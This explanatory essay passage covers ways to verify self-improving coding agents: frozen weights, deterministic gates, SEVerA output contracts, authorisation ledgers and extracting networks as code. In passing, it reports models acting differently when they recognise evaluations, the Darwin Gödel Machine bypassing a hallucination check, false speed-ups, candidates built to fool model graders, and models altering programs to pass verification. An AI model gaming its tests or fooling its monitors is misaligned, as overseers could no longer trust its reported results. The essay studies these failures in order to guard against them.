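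Large AI companies test for much more than accuracy, and outside reviewers have begun to judge how much those tests establish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. In October 2026, three researchers at the evaluation group METR assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal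 version of the report.

METR had better access when it reviewed another section of the same report. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test problems are not a fair sample of real use, and another 198,000 problems of the same kind would only measure the test behaviour more precisely.

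Some of the most serious risks don't yet have an agreed score to put into the formula. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them.

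## Keeping the improvement outside the weights, or checking outputs instead

If the company never changes its model's weights, it never has to prove anything about new ones. The gate can compare hashes to confirm that the installed file is unchanged. Keeping the weights fixed also rules out the side effects of fine-tuning, such as emergent misalignment. The coding agent can still improve through changes to its code, its tools and the written instructions (prompts) that the model receives with each task.

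### Rewriting the code around a frozen model

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that improves in this way. It starts as a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then goes through this cycle 80 times:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
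2. That agent goes through the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and up to 200 if it does well.
4. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. The changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a chosen string. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one.

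Despite its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes and proves nothing about them. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, because whether a new tool helps depends on the model's training. The company could prove that a new file viewer returns lines 40 to 60 correctly, just as it can for the search function in change (a), but not that the model will fix more bugs with the viewer. Proving that a new prompt helps is harder still, because a prompt acts only through the network. Freezing the weights keeps proofs about the agent's code possible, but it doesn't allow proofs about how the whole agent will perform.

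The system doesn't even reject changes that lower the score. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected those ancestors.

The results on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, show how selection can exaggerate a gain. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, because the system had picked it partly for its luck on those tasks. The first agent had solved about 14% of both.

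*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve next, which the original system kept fixed. This version gained about as much on Polyglot as the original, and it also got better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It still keeps the models frozen and relies on tests instead of proofs.

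Gains from changing the code may not carry over to other tasks. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) reports gains of up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to select changes, but at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks, even with a method designed to prevent overfitting. An agent can also cheat on its tests. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese overview, reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check for hallucinations. It also reports that an agent called AIDE² spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The rewritten agent beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years, but AIDE² also produced some false speed-ups. The overview recommends hidden tests and private scoring over prompts that tell the agent not to cheat.

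### Choosing between prompts

*Local-First RSI* (Kong, 2026) tested how much the choice of scorer matters. One small model repeatedly rewrote a prompt for compacting text, and another followed the prompt. A fixed program scored each output against a stored reference. It then applied a paired sign-flip test, like the one Fan and colleagues used for weight edits, and kept the new prompt only if it passed. In every run that accepted at least two changes, the score rose from 0.65 to between 1.6 and 2.0, out of a maximum of 2.0. Each accepted change took about 21 minutes on a single Apple computer.

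Kong also planted 11 bad candidates designed to fool a grader. Over three trials, the fixed program kept none of them and chose the real improvement every time. A language model with 32 billion weights, used as the grader, kept 8 of the 11 and never chose the real improvement. Eleven is a small sample, and a grader that let through 20% of such candidates would still stop all 11 about 9% of the time. But the difference between the two graders is too large for chance to explain. Kong concludes that a grader must not have the same weaknesses as what it grades.

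*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. One model, the judge, rated code, while a second model rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version scored best. In an early prototype, the second model cut so much from the instructions that the judge had nothing left to grade against. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the selection step chose that version as the winner. The paper recommends that a mechanical rejection always override a model's approval.

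Model judges aren't always too lenient. In *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026), an agent adds new operations to a small programming language. A model judge admitted none of 138 faulty operations, and it rejected six deliberately mislabelled ones that the deterministic gate let through. It also rejected 2 of 14 correct operations, while the gate rejected 1. The paper still prefers the gate, mainly because an auditor can rerun its checks and get the same verdict.

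A fixed program can also choose badly if its test is too noisy. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) examined seven methods for improving prompts, skills and memories, using six models and more than 10 million model calls. Helpful changes existed, but the methods were no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. Kong's loop avoided this problem partly because its gains were large, about 1 point, compared with noise of 0.3 to 0.4.

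A stricter test reduces such errors but also rejects useful changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared accepting any higher score with requiring a statistically significant gain. On one classification task, the strict rule led to a final score 7.4 points lower for a small model and 12.3 points lower for a larger one. The gate in *Cortex* (2026) kept none of the 5 harmful changes or 20 placebos, but it kept only 2 of the 4 changes known to be good. The placebo result is also weaker than it looks, because the agent never opened any of the placebos.

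### Checking every output

The company can also let the weights change and apply a fixed check to the model's answers, like the earlier check for patches. If ordinary code withholds every answer that fails the check, every released answer meets the requirement, whatever the weights are.

Proofs are the ideal output for this method. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, from July 2026, the agents can rewrite their own methods but not the trusted runtime. The runtime ignores an agent's report of success, combines the original theorem with the agent's proof, and has Lean check the result. It rejects placeholders for missing steps and commands that could swap in a different theorem. It also runs the agent's code in a separate process, on a copy of the workspace.

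Over 15 generations, the best agent's solve rate on 244 held-out problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. The rate did not rise steadily, because the system selected agents by their scores on other problems. A new version could therefore be worse at finding proofs, but it could not get credit for an invalid proof if Lean and the runtime worked correctly. This would also hold if the agents had changed their model's weights, because the runtime checks only the proof.

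Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, extend this to outputs other than proofs. A language model writes an agent as a program in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. Each call to a model inside that program has a precondition Φ and a contract Ψ, which its output must meet. The call works like this:

1. The model produces an answer, and a checking program evaluates Ψ on it.
2. If the answer passes, the call returns it.
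3. If it fails, the model receives the clauses that it violated and tries again, up to five attempts in total.
4. If every attempt fails, the call returns the output of a fallback, an ordinary program with a proof that it always meets Ψ.

For a model with weights θ, let f_θ(x) be what the call returns for input x. Banerjee and colleagues prove that

for every θ and every x, if Φ(x) then Ψ(x, f_θ(x))

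Every returned answer meets the contract because it either passed the check or came from the fallback, whose answers also meet the contract. Neither case depends on θ, so the proof still holds after any fine-tuning. Dafny's verifier then uses these contracts to prove that the whole agent meets the user's specification.

The contract for the company's coding agent could be that a patch changes nothing in the test folder, and the fallback could be an empty patch.

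The table shows results for the plain model and for SEVerA, which had no violations in any of these tests.

| Task | Contract | Plain model: solved | Plain model: violations | SEVerA: solved | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | only annotations may change | 73.7% | 8.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | only annotations may change | 68.7% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
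| Retail customer service | every action follows the shop's policy | 11.3% | 76.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | every action follows the airline's policy | 13.2% | 68.4% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | the answer is a well-formed expression | 38.3% | 10.6% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The contracts probably helped the agents as well as restricting them. In program annotation, the plain model sometimes passed verification by changing the program it was supposed to annotate. The contracts prevented this, so the language model that wrote the agents had to find better methods, such as a separate repair step for each kind of error.

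The guarantee covers only what the contract specifies. On the word problems, every SEVerA answer was a well-formed expression, but about a third were wrong. The airline agent followed the policy in every action and still failed almost half of its customers. The guarantee also depends on parts that SEVerA doesn't verify, including the checking programs, the stated properties of library functions, and the translation from Dafny to Python.

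### Work that has no contract

A contract requires a program that can tell from a single answer whether that answer is acceptable. Suppose a customer asks the company's model whether to rewrite an old system or keep repairing it. A program can check that the reply is short and contains no suspicious links. It can't check whether the advice is good, because that depends on the customer's business and may not be known for years. Research judgement has the same problem. If a model picks one of ten possible experiments, nobody learns what the other nine would have shown.

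It is also hard to write a fallback for such work. An empty patch leaves the software unchanged, but refusing to give advice may leave a customer with an urgent problem. Even a safe fallback may be nearly useless. In four of the five tests in the table, the fallback alone solved at most 5.4% of the tasks.

If the company used a second model as the checking program, the proof would guarantee only that this judge approves each answer. A fine-tune that taught the model to fool the judge would satisfy the contract, much as Kong's planted prompts did. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* accepts that model judges are still the only scalable way to assess meaning, so it adds mechanical checks instead of removing the judge.

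A long plan can be harmful even if each step meets its contract. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that splits into two successors, one allowed to read sensitive data and the other allowed to send messages outside the company. Each permission is acceptable alone, but together they allow a leak. Also, if the original agent could spend 100 units and both successors inherit its budget, the pair can spend 200.

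Their protocol keeps a ledger that no agent can change. When an agent splits, the ledger divides the remaining budget between the successors and cuts off the original agent at the same moment. The ledger also authorises complete actions, such as sending particular data to a particular destination, so two agents can't combine separate permissions into a new one. Zhu and Wang prove that the agents' total authority stays within the original grant, provided that every protected action goes through the ledger and the records are correct. They tried the protocol on an agent whose edit tool the Darwin Gödel Machine had modified.

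The proof holds even if the agents are hostile, so it would also hold after their weights change. It guarantees that a plan stays within its budget and includes only permitted actions, but not that the plan is good.

### Turning a network into code

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes using training only to discover how to do a task. Researchers would then extract the learned method as code, prove that the code is correct, and run it in place of the network.

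Take a small recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. Suppose it has learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Its memory is a single number that stays close to 0.9 after an odd number of 1s and close to −0.9 otherwise. If we round these values to 1 and 0 and list what happens for each combination of memory s and next bit b, we get a table with four rows. One line of code reproduces it:

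s := s XOR b

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The proof uses the loop invariant "after i bits, s is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd". The proof covers strings of any length, while the network's memory might drift from 0.9 on a string longer than any in its training data.

*Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents an automated method for turning recurrent networks into Python programs. Its tasks involve only bits and integers, so the network's memory is the only part that needs rounding. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen changed the design of transformers so that a trained one could be converted into Python automatically. These models performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on a range of small problems, and the researchers could find errors with ordinary code-analysis tools. *Weights to Code* (2026)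 also extracts readable programs from a specially designed transformer.

Extraction from ordinary language models has not come close to this. In the modified GPT-2 described earlier, the symbolic program replaced one mechanism for quotation marks and left the rest of the network in place.

Nobody has to prove that the code and the network agree if the code replaces the network. If the network keeps running and the code only explains it, a proof about the code guarantees nothing about the network until someone proves how the two are related. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out conditions for such an explanation, including that each stage of the program must match the corresponding part of the network without too much error. A small error may be acceptable in an explanation, but a proof about the network has to bound how much that error affects the final answer.

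Extraction also doesn't produce a specification. The bit-counting program has one because "an odd number of 1s" has an exact definition. A bug-fixing program extracted from the company's model would be as hard to specify as the model itself. If it contained billions of unexplained constants, it would also be no easier to verify.

For tasks simple enough to extract today, such as the renaming in change (d), a language model can often write the program directly.

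### What the company gives up by freezing the weights

One objection to freezing the weights is that the largest improvements in AI have come from training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Darwin Gödel Machine is limited by its underlying model, and suggest a later version could rewrite its own training script.

On the mathematical word problems in SEVerA, the plain model solved 38.3%. Adding the checked program and better prompts raised this to 53.2% with the weights frozen, and fine-tuning raised it to 66.0%. These percentages fit a test set of just 47 problems, with 18, 25 and 31 solved. On those counts, the changes around the model added seven solved problems and training added six, too few to say which matters more.

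Zhang and colleagues also put different models into their first agent and their best one, and tested them on SWE-bench:

| Model | First agent | Best agent | Gain from the new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |

Moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 did not help the first agent, but it raised the best agent's score by 9.5 points. Here the code mattered more than the newer model, contrary to the objection. But the same code improved the score four times as much with Claude 3.7 as with o3-mini. A company that never updated its model would therefore lose some of the benefit of better code as well as the benefit of better weights.

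There may also be a lot of room for improvement outside the weights. The best self-modifying Lean agent solved 45.1% of its test problems. Goedel-Architect, which uses a fixed prover in a workflow designed by people, reached 99.2% on the same benchmark. The two systems may use models of different strength, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference.

None of these experiments gives training and code changes the same budget, so they can't show how much a company loses by freezing its model's weights. They also cover only a few rounds of improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys both approaches and finds that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at making new ones, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

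The company can use a deterministic gate without freezing its weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes programs that edit its own weights, and the system keeps or rejects each edit based on fixed grading on 500 problems the model never sees. The loop stops after three generations without an accepted edit. Like Kong's gate for prompts, this one is hard to game, but passing it proves nothing about performance on other problems.

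The company could also combine a check like SEVerA's with the switchable adapter described earlier. It would use the fine-tuned adapter only to write patches, which can have a contract, and keep using the original weights to advise customers, because that advice has no contract to check it against.
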